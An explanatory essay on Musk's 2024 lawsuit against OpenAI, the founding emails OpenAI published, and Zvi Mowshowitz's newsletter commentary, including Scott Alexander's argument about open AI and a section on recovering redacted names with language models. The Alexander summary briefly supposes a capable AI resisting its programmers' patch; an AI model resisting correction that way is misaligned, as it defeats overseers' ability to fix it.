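# Zvi Mowshowitz on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the founding emails published in March 2024

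## The lawsuit of February 2024 and the newsletter that covered it

On 29 February 2024 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, sued OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and given it about $44 million. He accused its leaders of turning it into a closed business that worked for Microsoft's profit. On 5 March OpenAI (2024) replied with a public post quoting some of the founders' early emails. That same week Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter about AI, covered the suit and the reply in a short section called "Oh Elon".

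Much of the dispute is over what "Open" means in OpenAI's name. Musk said the founders had promised to publish research and code for anyone to use. OpenAI's leaders said they had promised only to share the benefits of AI widely.

### OpenAI from 2015 to early 2024

The laboratory was Sam Altman's idea. In May 2015 Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that backs young start-ups, emailed Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened the lawsuit, quotes the email. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI laboratories, and Musk had tried to put together a rival bid. Both men's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines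 as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Greg Brockman, whom Altman had recruited, became chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever left Google to become chief scientist, a decision Musk says Sutskever made after Musk called him on the day of the announcement. According to his lawyers, Musk gave over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017, more than any other donor in either year, and he also paid the rent on the first office. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company but could not agree on how. Musk stepped down as co-chair in February 2018 but kept donating smaller sums until 2020.

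In March 2019 the nonprofit announced a capped-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. As OpenAI described it at the time, investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap that each negotiated in advance, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit kept control. Only a minority of its directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors also received a written warning that they should regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

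Altman became chief executive that year. Around the same time, Microsoft pledged $1 billion and supplied cloud computing, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. By late 2023 Microsoft had committed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI and, by Musk's account, owned 49% of the for-profit arm.

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with it. Investors and employees protested, and four days later he returned as chief executive. Sutskever and two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. When Musk sued three months later, OpenAI was still a nonprofit in control of a business, which NBC Miami reported was worth more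 than $80 billion.

### The complaint

Musk named Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI entities as defendants. He did not sue Microsoft, although the complaint is in large part about Microsoft.

Musk's case rested on what his lawyers called the Founding Agreement. They said he, Altman and Brockman had agreed on two things in 2015. The new laboratory would be a nonprofit that developed AGI for the benefit of humanity, not for a company seeking to maximise shareholder profits. It would also be open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", which meant that OpenAI could withhold technology for safety reasons but not for commercial ones.

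No single signed document bears the name Founding Agreement. The lawyers assembled it from several texts, three of which they attached:

- OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015. Under its terms the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", exists for nobody's private gain, and holds property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes.
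- An email exchange of 24 June 2015. Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with a foundation owning the technology and safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied: "Agree on all."
- The public announcement of December 2015, in which the founders described a research company free of any need to generate a financial return.

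Musk dated the breach to 2023. He did not object to the capped-profit company itself, and his lawyers accepted that OpenAI had set it up, at least at first, to fund the nonprofit's mission. They also wrote approvingly of OpenAI's early openness. It had released the code and trained model for its first GPT system, and then all of GPT-2 despite worries about misuse. In 2020 it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, but still published a paper detailed enough for others to build similar models. By Musk's account, this openness ended with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI kept the model's design secret and charged for its use, and Musk alleged that the reasons were mainly commercial.

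The lawyers compared OpenAI to a charity that collects donations to protect the Amazon rainforest and then uses the money to set up a logging company. They also objected on tax grounds, estimating that a donor to a nonprofit gets back about half of each dollar in lower taxes. If a start-up could raise donations first and later move the results into a for-profit company, they argued, its backers would get a public subsidy that ordinary investors do not, and every competitor would have to do the same.

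Musk went further and claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI. His lawyers pointed to its exam results, including scores in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school admission. They also cited a paper by Microsoft's own researchers, who thought GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

The claim mattered because of Microsoft's licence, which covered only technology short of AGI. Whatever counted as AGI stayed with OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached that point. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had hand-picked the new directors after November 2023, that these directors lacked the expertise to make the decision independently, and that Microsoft's financial interest gave them every reason to put it off for ever. He therefore wanted a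 court to decide in the board's place. A ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have taken OpenAI's best model out of Microsoft's licence. He made a more tentative claim of the same kind about Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project that he knew of from press reports. (The AGI clause outlasted this lawsuit. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed new terms in April 2026 which, as the programmer Simon Willison read them, ended it.)

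Musk's lawyers pleaded five causes of action, the separate legal grounds on which a plaintiff asks a court to act. The first was breach of contract. Musk claimed that he had given money, advice and help with recruiting in return for the Founding Agreement, and that the defendants had broken it by licensing GPT-4 to Microsoft, keeping its design from the public, and letting Microsoft into the boardroom. He also pleaded promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court enforce a promise even without a full contract if someone reasonably relied on the promise and was harmed as a result.

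The remaining grounds concerned Musk's position as a donor. He alleged a breach of fiduciary duty, arguing that California law requires those who accept a charitable gift to spend it on the donor's intended purpose. He also alleged that OpenAI had solicited donations under false pretences, in violation of the state's law on unfair business practices. Finally, he asked for an accounting, which would force the defendants to open their books and show what had happened to the donations and the technology they funded.

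Musk asked for a jury trial. He wanted the court to order OpenAI to resume making its research and technology available to the public, and to forbid the use of the nonprofit or its assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or anyone else. He also asked the court to find formally that GPT-4 was AGI and that Q* or other models in development were too. He sought the return of money the defendants had received through the alleged practices, along with unspecified damages, and promised to give any damages to charity.

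### OpenAI's first response

OpenAI at first declined to comment publicly. Its earliest known response is a memo that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon sent to staff on Friday 1 March. *Memos* (Axios, 2024) printed long extracts from it.

On AGI, Kwon wrote that GPT-4 could solve small tasks in many jobs, but that the ratio of work done by humans to work done by GPT-4 "remains staggeringly high". He said a real AGI could devise new solutions to longstanding problems, which GPT-4 could not. Kwon was judging the model by its share of the economy's work, while Musk had argued from its test scores.

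Kwon argued that OpenAI served its mission best by building the most advanced systems and selling broad access to them, which brought in capital, put the technology in many people's hands and let the company keep guardrails on it. He rejected the idea that open-sourcing the technology was the key to the mission. He also insisted that OpenAI, not Microsoft, decided what OpenAI researched and built, and noted that the two companies competed for customers with ChatGPT and Copilot.

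Kwon wrote in the memo that the claims "may stem from Elon's regrets about not being involved with the company today" (quoted in Metz, 2024, *OpenAI 'categorically disagrees' with Elon Musk's lawsuit against it*). He did not dispute that Musk was central to OpenAI's early days. But he told staff that Musk had once sought majority equity and full initial control, and had later suggested a merger with Tesla, and that OpenAI's leaders had thought neither was right for the mission. Altman sent his own note, warning staff that "the attacks will keep coming." He also called Musk a hero of his and said he missed the person who used to compete by building better technology.

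### Zvi Mowshowitz and his newsletter

Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a free newsletter mainly about AI. Its core is a weekly survey of developments in the field, from new products to regulation to the risk that AI kills everyone. A single week's survey can run past 10,000 words. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* has a segment about that length.

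In his newsletter, Mowshowitz quotes posts, papers and announcements, often whole, and adds a few sentences of comment on each. He explains on its description page that he trims quotations and fixes typos, usually without marking the change, and that readers should check the original where it matters. He considers himself a journalist, but he prioritizes speed and admits that he cannot fully check every fact. In a comment under another weekly post, he remarked that many subscribers read him so that they don't have to follow the argument on Twitter themselves.

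Mowshowitz, like much of his audience, worries about catastrophe from AI, and he was not a natural ally of OpenAI, the company Musk was suing. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, the host introduced him as someone who had spent "as much time as literally anyone in the world" tracking AI over the previous two years. Mowshowitz called it reasonable to take a job doing real safety work at a leading laboratory, but he thought people who directly advance the most powerful systems, at OpenAI or elsewhere, were "doing a bad thing". He would have been glad to see every laboratory pause, though he saw practically no chance of that within six months.

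Mowshowitz had opposed the open release of powerful models well before the lawsuit. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download and modify, and he reviewed it in *Llama We Doing This Again?* (2023). He objected that nobody can recall or fully patch such a model. Publishing ordinary open-source software helps security because users who find a flaw want it fixed. But if the flaw is that a model will help with something dangerous, the users who want that help will refuse the fix. Meta had tested how Llama 2 responded to hostile questions, but people could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and he saw no sign that the testers had tried this.

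He called the release of Llama 2 "both inevitable and harmless" for the time being and granted that open models could be very useful in the short run. He feared that somebody could turn a later model into something truly dangerous, perhaps years after its release, and that "we would be left with no good options." By that autumn his weekly survey had a recurring section titled "Open Source AI is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This".

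Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #54* opened with the release of Claude 3, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that he thought was probably the best then available in some respects. It covered the lawsuit in "Oh Elon", one of 25 entries in the table of contents, listed between a copyright ruling in China and a model trained on DNA. Mowshowitz wrote only a few short paragraphs of that section himself. Most of the rest is OpenAI's post of 5 March, which he reproduced at length, telling readers that most of them could skim or skip it.

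## What OpenAI published on 5 March 2024

OpenAI titled its post "OpenAI and Elon Musk". Altman, Brockman and Sutskever signed it with two other founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. They said they would ask the court to dismiss all of Musk's claims, and gave their own history of the relationship. They wrote that building AGI had turned out to need far more money than a nonprofit could raise. They said Musk had agreed that a for-profit company was necessary and had wanted to control it, and that he had understood early on that the mission did not oblige OpenAI to open-source AGI.

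Four numbered notes in the post pointed to copies of emails. A GitHub user, sdan (2024), posted a transcription online on 6 March. OpenAI had blacked out the email addresses, several names and a few longer passages. Musk wrote most of the messages. Altman and Brockman, the two people he was suing, wrote none, so readers could see what Musk had told OpenAI's leaders but very little of what they had told him.

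### The billion-dollar commitment

On 22 November 2015, less than three weeks before the launch, Musk wrote to Brockman and copied in Altman. He had seen a draft of the announcement and wanted it to appeal more to the general public, with a longer version for recruits. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." When OpenAI quoted the email in the body of its post, it left out "This is real", although those words make his offer sound firmer.

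The founders took his advice. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) listed nine donors, among them Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing business, and said they had committed $1 billion in total. It expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

OpenAI said in March 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total was roughly $135 million, or about 13.5% of the billion, and Musk's contribution was under 4.5% of the billion. If the whole billion had been due and Musk had covered what the others did not give, he would have owed close to $910 million, about twenty times what he paid.

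At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed Musk on the gap. Musk answered, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). His complaint had listed $44 million. He said he had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017, and that he had also given OpenAI his ideas and reputation.

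The shortfall is embarrassing for Musk, but it is weak evidence of a broken promise. He set no date for the money, and the public announcement made clear that OpenAI would not need most of it for years. Nine donors made the billion-dollar commitment, and Musk privately offered to back it, though a reader of Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* might think he alone pledged the money. The email also has little to do with what he was suing over, since a donor who gave less than he offered can still object to how a charity used the money.

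### "Yup"

The exchange about openness began on 2 January 2016 with an email congratulating Musk on landing a SpaceX rocket. OpenAI blacked out the sender's name, but a trial exhibit printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that it was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis had seen Musk and others from OpenAI praising open-source AI in interviews. He warned that it was no "panacea" for safety and might make the world more dangerous. He asked how Musk would answer the points in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which Scott Alexander had published on his blog six days after OpenAI's launch.

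Alexander opens with a parable set in 1920. A group of powerful people worry that one country will corner the world's uranium, build the first atomic bomb and rule everyone else. Their physicists invent a bomb that needs no uranium and anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford. If the builder gets it slightly wrong, it destroys a hemisphere. The group sends instructions to every household so that nobody can have a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

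Alexander was responding to an interview that Musk and Altman had given to the journalist Steven Levy. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a "Dr. Evil" who used its work. Altman replied that most people are good, and that if many people had AIs, they would stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander was more afraid of a "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first and does not check whether the AI can be controlled. Dr. Evil would at least have his AI under control. A careful "Dr. Good" spends years on testing, so he loses any fair race. His only hope is that the best researchers join him and give him a long lead. If he publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the AI on, so Alexander argued that open source lets the most careless person in the world decide when that happens.

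Alexander accepted that openness has a benefit, because it stops anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only powerful AI. He thought whether this was worth the risk depended partly on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, there will be many systems of similar ability, it will matter who owns them, and OpenAI's plan makes sense. In a hard takeoff, an AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. His example is an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun a month later. Ordinary people would then have useful AIs of their own for hardly any time. He thought a hard takeoff was a serious possibility because evolution had done something similar. It took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He suggested that once researchers had the basic principles,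 they might only need to simulate more neurons.

It also mattered whether people could control a powerful AI. Computers do what programmers tell them to do, which is often not what the programmers meant. When Google Maps directs someone over a cliff, Google can patch it, but a much more capable system might resist the patch. Researchers would have to find the faults while the AI was still weak, and if they had already published the design, others would not wait for them to do this.

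Alexander thought concentrated power was far less dangerous than human extinction. He expected governments to break up or regulate a company that grew too strong, and he was fairly relaxed even about Google taking over the world. Musk and Altman would have disagreed with him most on this point, since they had founded OpenAI largely to prevent that outcome. Alexander ended by hoping that OpenAI had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

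The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander recommended, addressed the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He distinguished kinds of openness that Alexander had treated together. In the passage quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about source code and science could make the race closer and leave the winner no room for precautions.

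Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever within minutes, and Sutskever answered in under an hour. He summarised the essay as warning that, if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, OpenAI would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enormous amounts of hardware to build unsafe AI by open-sourcing everything. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

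Sutskever accepted Alexander's reasoning but not his conclusion. Alexander thought AI should probably be no more open than nuclear weapons, while Sutskever wanted to publish for now and stop later. That plan is difficult to reconcile with a hard takeoff, in which there may be little warning that it is time to stop, and Sutskever did not explain how OpenAI would know.

In the body of its post, OpenAI quoted only the middle of Sutskever's message, followed by the "Yup". It left out the opening sentence about a hard takeoff and replaced the remark about recruitment with an ellipsis. Readers could open the note to see the whole message, and VentureBeat quoted the recruitment remark the next day. But the short version was widely repeated. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) and InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private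 Emails* both ended the quotation where OpenAI had.

The missing remark makes OpenAI look worse. Kantrowitz (2024), in *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, concluded from it that openness had been "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source". This goes a little too far, because Musk and Altman had also said in public that openness was meant to spread power. But recruitment was the only reason Sutskever gave his colleagues for sharing everything. In the launch announcement three weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world, but it had not warned researchers that this might be temporary.

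The missing sentence about a hard takeoff matters more for the lawsuit. Musk's lawyers had allowed for secrecy on safety grounds, which was Sutskever's reason for it. Musk could consistently agree with him in 2016 and still object if OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret to make money for Microsoft. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI continues to litigate in court of public opinion* (2024) described Musk's "Yup" as perhaps the biggest "smoking gun" in the emails, but on this point the reply is compatible with his complaint.

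Sutskever's definition of "Open" is harder for Musk to dismiss, because it allowed OpenAI to keep its name and mission while sharing only the benefits. Musk's one-word reply, sent five minutes later, is weak evidence that he had thought this through. But he knew three weeks after the launch that the head of research did not expect to keep publishing everything, and he did not object. Altman had already raised the idea in the June 2015 email to which Musk replied "Agree on all", saying they would keep discussing which work to open-source and which not to.

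### Tesla as a "cash cow"

By early 2018 the founders had failed to agree on a for-profit structure, and OpenAI still needed money. Shortly before midnight on 31 January, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had since recruited to Tesla, emailed Musk his view of the problem. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman four hours later. OpenAI blacked out Karpathy's name when it published the exchange.

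Karpathy began with the cost of competing with Google. Besides DeepMind, Google had other research groups, its own AI chips and its own machine-learning software, and he estimated that it accounted for about a third of all research in the field. He suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. He argued that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s, that other laboratories could copy any improvement almost as soon as it was published, and that even a clever algorithm achieved little without a lot of computing power. OpenAI was "burning cash" and had no way of raising enough to compete seriously with Google, an $800 billion company.

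Karpathy considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit business. That would probably attract a lot of investment, but building a product from scratch would take years and distract from research, and investors might push the laboratory in the wrong direction. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". Tesla already had a supply chain for the Model 3, which had an onboard computer and an internet connection. OpenAI's researchers could help Tesla reach full self-driving, perhaps in two or three years. Tesla would then sell far more cars, and the money would pay for AI research. He saw no other way to get funding on Google's scale within a decade.

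Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that this was "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance was small. The plan also relied on money that Tesla did not yet have. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Business Insider dated the email to a time when Model 3 production had put Tesla in serious financial difficulty.

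This exchange is hard to reconcile with Musk's complaint in the 2024 lawsuit that OpenAI had in effect become a subsidiary of Microsoft. Six years earlier he had wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which he ran and in which he was the largest shareholder. Neither he nor Karpathy addressed in these messages how the nonprofit would stay independent of Tesla's other shareholders.

Karpathy also made an argument about openness that OpenAI did not quote in the body of its post. He warned that a laboratory that kept publishing its research but could not seriously compete with Google might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. This argument was about competition, not safety, and Musk endorsed the message containing it. His endorsement is arguably better evidence than the "Yup" that he did not regard open research as a fixed principle.

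In the email, Musk backed a for-profit owner for OpenAI, on the advice of someone who had considered making OpenAI itself for-profit and thought that a worse idea. So OpenAI claimed too much when it cited the email as evidence that Musk had recognised the need for a for-profit entity. Metz and Ghaffary likewise reported that the emails showed him backing OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit business.

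### "0%. Not 1%."

On 26 December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, Musk emailed Sutskever and Brockman again, copying Altman, with the subject line "I feel I should reiterate". He put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless there was "a dramatic change in execution and resources". He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote. He added that he really hoped he was wrong.

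The roughly $135 million that the nonprofit raised from all its donors would have lasted about seven weeks at even $1 billion a year. OpenAI announced the capped-profit company less than three months after this email, so its leaders can fairly say that Musk had told them in writing how much money they needed. He did not tell them where to get it or mention a for-profit company.

It is also unclear how much this helps OpenAI against the complaint, because Musk was suing over GPT-4, not over the capped-profit company. In 2018 he wanted OpenAI to raise billions, but that does not settle whether it could keep GPT-4's design secret and license the model to Microsoft five years later.

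OpenAI was loose with the email's date and wording too. Its post said that Musk had left in February 2018 "saying that our probability of success was 0". None of the published emails from that time contains this. On 1 February he had written that the chance of matching Google through Tesla was small but not zero. The 0% figure comes from an email he sent ten months later, and it assumed that OpenAI would carry on as it was. He may well have said something similar aloud when he left, since by December he was "reiterating", but OpenAI published no record of it.

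### Claims without an email behind them

The four exchanges date from November 2015, January 2016, early 2018 and December 2018. None is from 2017, when Musk and the others negotiated over a for-profit company. OpenAI's most serious claims about him concern those negotiations.

OpenAI said that in late 2017 it and Musk had decided to create a for-profit entity, and that he had wanted "majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO". Neither statement had a footnote. Kwon had told staff much the same four days earlier, but he was also speaking for the company. In March 2024 readers had only the word of five founders, two of whom Musk was suing. OpenAI published messages from the negotiations in a later post.

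OpenAI also published no document to support its claim that Musk had withheld funding in the middle of the talks, leaving LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to cover salaries and running costs.

OpenAI likewise published no email to support its account of Musk's departure. It said he had planned to build a rival AGI project inside Tesla, and had told the team he supported OpenAI finding its own way to raise billions. The second claim would be important if true, because it would mean Musk left knowing that OpenAI would seek very large sums elsewhere, and approved. OpenAI published no documents for the funding totals either, but Musk's own figure of about $44 million agrees with OpenAI's "less than $45M".

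In his first public reply, Musk posted on X that he would drop the lawsuit if OpenAI changed its name to "ClosedAI". InformationWeek noted that he did not address the emails or the allegations.

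## What Zvi Mowshowitz said, and how well it holds

Mowshowitz wrote only about 300 words of "Oh Elon" himself. He asked whether anyone had "bingo", summed up the complaint in a sentence, and remarked, "Never has anyone more wanted something to be one way." The line alludes to the television drama *The Wire*, in which a drug dealer tells a security guard that the guard wants it to be one way, but it's the other way. In Mowshowitz's view, the reality was that nobody had breached a contract and GPT-4 was not AGI. For the legal argument, he sent readers to a Twitter thread by Cecilia Ziniti, a technology lawyer. He also linked to a market on the lawsuit at Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. He had considered making one, "but this seems so profoundly silly".

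### The missing contract

To win a claim for breach of contract, a plaintiff must show that one side made an offer, the other accepted it, and each gave or promised something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant failed to do its part and that the plaintiff suffered a loss. The terms have to be definite enough for a court to tell whether anyone broke them. Aaron Hall, a lawyer for businesses and nonprofits, gives the example of two people who agree that one will paint the other's house but have not settled the price, date, colour or number of coats. A court may fill in a reasonable price, but it needs enough detail to know what the painter was supposed to do.

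Musk had certainly given OpenAI money, but it was hard for him to show what OpenAI had promised in return. A certificate of incorporation, which founders file with the state to create a corporation, sets out the corporation's purposes and is not a bargain with any donor. Nilay Patel objected on these grounds in an article for The Verge, which techyes reposted as *Elon musk suing openai nightmare 1l contracts exam*. Even if a court read the certificate as a promise, OpenAI had said only that it would "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable". Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown who assessed the case alongside Brakman Reiser (2024), called this a loose commitment and "not particularly demanding".

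The emails were no more definite. When Musk wrote "Agree on all", he was agreeing, among other things, to an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source, so that question was still unsettled. James Denaro, a lawyer whom VentureBeat interviewed the day after Musk sued, asked whether there was "an actual agreement, and if so, to do exactly what". He also asked whether the founders had ruled out proprietary products altogether, or whether OpenAI could have some open technology and some closed.

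Hall thought there was a contract, because the founders had made and accepted an offer in emails and other documents, and each had contributed something. He pointed out that the line about open-sourcing is not standard language for a nonprofit, so someone must have written it specially for OpenAI. He concluded that Musk had "a very strong case", though he had read only the complaint and told his audience to take his analysis with a grain of salt.

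Hall's argument is good on offer, acceptance and consideration but weak on definite terms. Courts can fill in a missing price for painting a house by looking at what other painters charge, but there was no comparable standard for how much an AI laboratory should publish. Musk's fallback claim, promissory estoppel, has the same problem because California courts enforce only clear promises.

So Mowshowitz was right about the contract, and most of the lawyers journalists consulted that month tended to agree with him. Zahn's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI. Some legal experts cast doubt on the case* (2024) reported similar doubts on the first day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk himself later conceded the point on the witness stand.

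Mowshowitz was also right that GPT-4 was not AGI. In March 2024 it could pass a bar exam but could not do a lawyer's job, so it did not meet OpenAI's definition. Musk had to show that GPT-4 was AGI to take it out of Microsoft's licence, but not to win the case. His complaint that OpenAI had kept the model's design secret for commercial reasons did not depend on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

"Silly" is harder to defend, because the suit raised a question that deserves an answer, even if a lawsuit may be the wrong way to raise it. Denaro thought the suit was "probably a stretch" legally, but he also thought Musk had made a "strong policy argument" about start-ups that raise tax-deductible donations first and turn for-profit later. He doubted that a court could resolve this and expected legislators or regulators would have to.

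Mowshowitz also judged the suit by Musk's behavior. He reproduced Musk's offer to drop the case if OpenAI renamed itself ClosedAI, and introduced it with "Here is how seriously Elon is taking this." In his table of contents, he described the lawsuit as an attempt to force OpenAI to change its name ("Kind of, yeah"). A new name would not have given Musk any of the court orders he had asked for, so it is fair to read the offer as a taunt, but it has no bearing on the merits of the case.

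OpenAI took the suit seriously. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk*, reported on 12 March that its lawyers called Musk's claims fictitious and contrived. Altman feared that the lawsuit was a ruse to get at OpenAI's proprietary technology. Musk by then had his own AI company, xAI. Anat Alon-Beck, a corporate law professor, told VentureBeat that this gave him "incentives to sabotage" OpenAI, and asked what judge would not see through that.

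### Closed, and called open

OpenAI quoted Sutskever's definition of "Open" and Musk's "Yup". Mowshowitz wrote in response that he fully supported OpenAI being closed, but hoped everyone could agree that this was "a pretty rich use of the word 'open.'"

The first judgement is about what a laboratory should do with a powerful model, and the second is about whether OpenAI described itself honestly. Mowshowitz had argued since at least the release of Llama 2 that a laboratory should not publish a powerful model, because nobody can take it back. Someone can agree with that, be glad that OpenAI withholds its models, and still object to it calling itself open.

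The evidence supports him on the name. Anyone who read the founders' interviews and launch announcement in 2015 would have taken "Open" to mean open research. Sutskever gave his narrower meaning in a private email, which OpenAI published eight years later, when the email helped its defense against Musk's lawsuit.

Kantrowitz made two points about the email that Mowshowitz did not mention. In an essay that also ran as TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, Kantrowitz called openness a recruiting tactic. The shortened email Mowshowitz reproduced did not include the remark about recruitment. Kantrowitz also noticed an awkward consequence of Sutskever's plan to share less as AGI came nearer. OpenAI had to be close to AGI to justify its secrecy, but not quite there if it was to keep licensing its models to Microsoft.

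Musk had accused OpenAI of soliciting donations under false pretences. A donor or researcher who took the "Open" in the name at face value in 2016 might have agreed, but Musk is badly placed to make the accusation himself, because he was one of the three people who received Sutskever's explanation.

Mowshowitz would have objected to Musk's remedy, a court order making OpenAI publish its technology, even if the legal case had been strong. The following week, Musk's own company said it would open-source its model, Grok. In *AI #55*, his next weekly survey, Mowshowitz wrote that he expected nothing especially bad from people misusing Grok, which was probably no better than the open models already available. He still thought the decision was bad because it made Musk more likely to release later models that could be dangerous and impossible to fix.

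### Sutskever's signature

Before quoting OpenAI's post, Mowshowitz pointed out that Ilya Sutskever was among its authors and asked, "Could he be a little bit back?"

Sutskever's position had been unclear since the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He had voted for the dismissal and, according to Fortune (2023), told Altman the news himself. Three days later he wrote on X that he deeply regretted taking part and had "never intended to harm OpenAI". When Altman returned, he said only that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at the company. People online kept asking what Sutskever had seen that made him act. Musk, who had called Sutskever the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success, also wanted to know.

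Sutskever's signature on the post was weak evidence that he was returning to work, since he could sign an account of 2016 without having any role at OpenAI in 2024. The post was about the company's founding, and all five people who signed it were founders. Sutskever had also written the message about openness that OpenAI was relying on, so leaving him out would have looked odd.

Mowshowitz only asked the question, and the answer turned out to be no. Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that said it would build nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence.

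### What a black bar gives away

Mowshowitz's longest comment was about how OpenAI had hidden the names in the emails. His example was Musk's message of December 2018, in which Musk wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of" someone. OpenAI had covered the name with a bar whose length depended on the length of the name. Mowshowitz wrote that several people had noticed this, including Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known among people who follow AI.

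The length of the bar helps someone guess the hidden name. Musk had just compared OpenAI with DeepMind and Google, so he probably meant one of their leaders. If he used a first name, the obvious candidates are Demis (Hassabis), Larry (Page), Sergey (Brin) and Sundar (Pichai). A bar five letters long rules out Sergey and Sundar, which have six letters each, and leaves Demis and Larry. A bar that matches the word's printed width exactly can reveal even more, because letters differ in width. In Arial, "Demis" is about a quarter wider than "Larry".

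Mowshowitz said he would have been confident of the name without the bar, after "about 0.2 seconds" of thought, and that the bar's length did not rule out Larry Page, the only other reasonable guess. He also showed a reconstruction by Anthropic's model Claude, with the same name.

Claude's answer adds little, because the model had the same clues and public facts about Google as Mowshowitz. But a language model could be more useful on longer passages. OpenAI had covered each word separately in places, and sdan's transcription of the December 2018 email has a run of about thirty hidden words. Each bar limits which words could fit, and grammar and subject matter limit them further. In *Using LLMs to Unredact Text*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) linked to early results from this method and suggested that a specialised system could learn to unredact text.

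Maxwell Bland, a researcher who had studied how to recover redacted text, commented under Schneier's post that the tool used to redact the Musk emails left information about the number of characters in place, and that its maker had not yet fixed this. He also warned that putting too much context into the prompt can bias a language model towards an expected answer. Another commenter, David Leppik, thought a language model was the wrong tool. He said a simple program can check which names fit when only a few are plausible, and that the length of the redaction bar does not help much when thousands are.

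The trial later confirmed the name. In the copy of the email in The Tech Emails Files, an archive of documents from court cases, Musk wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis".

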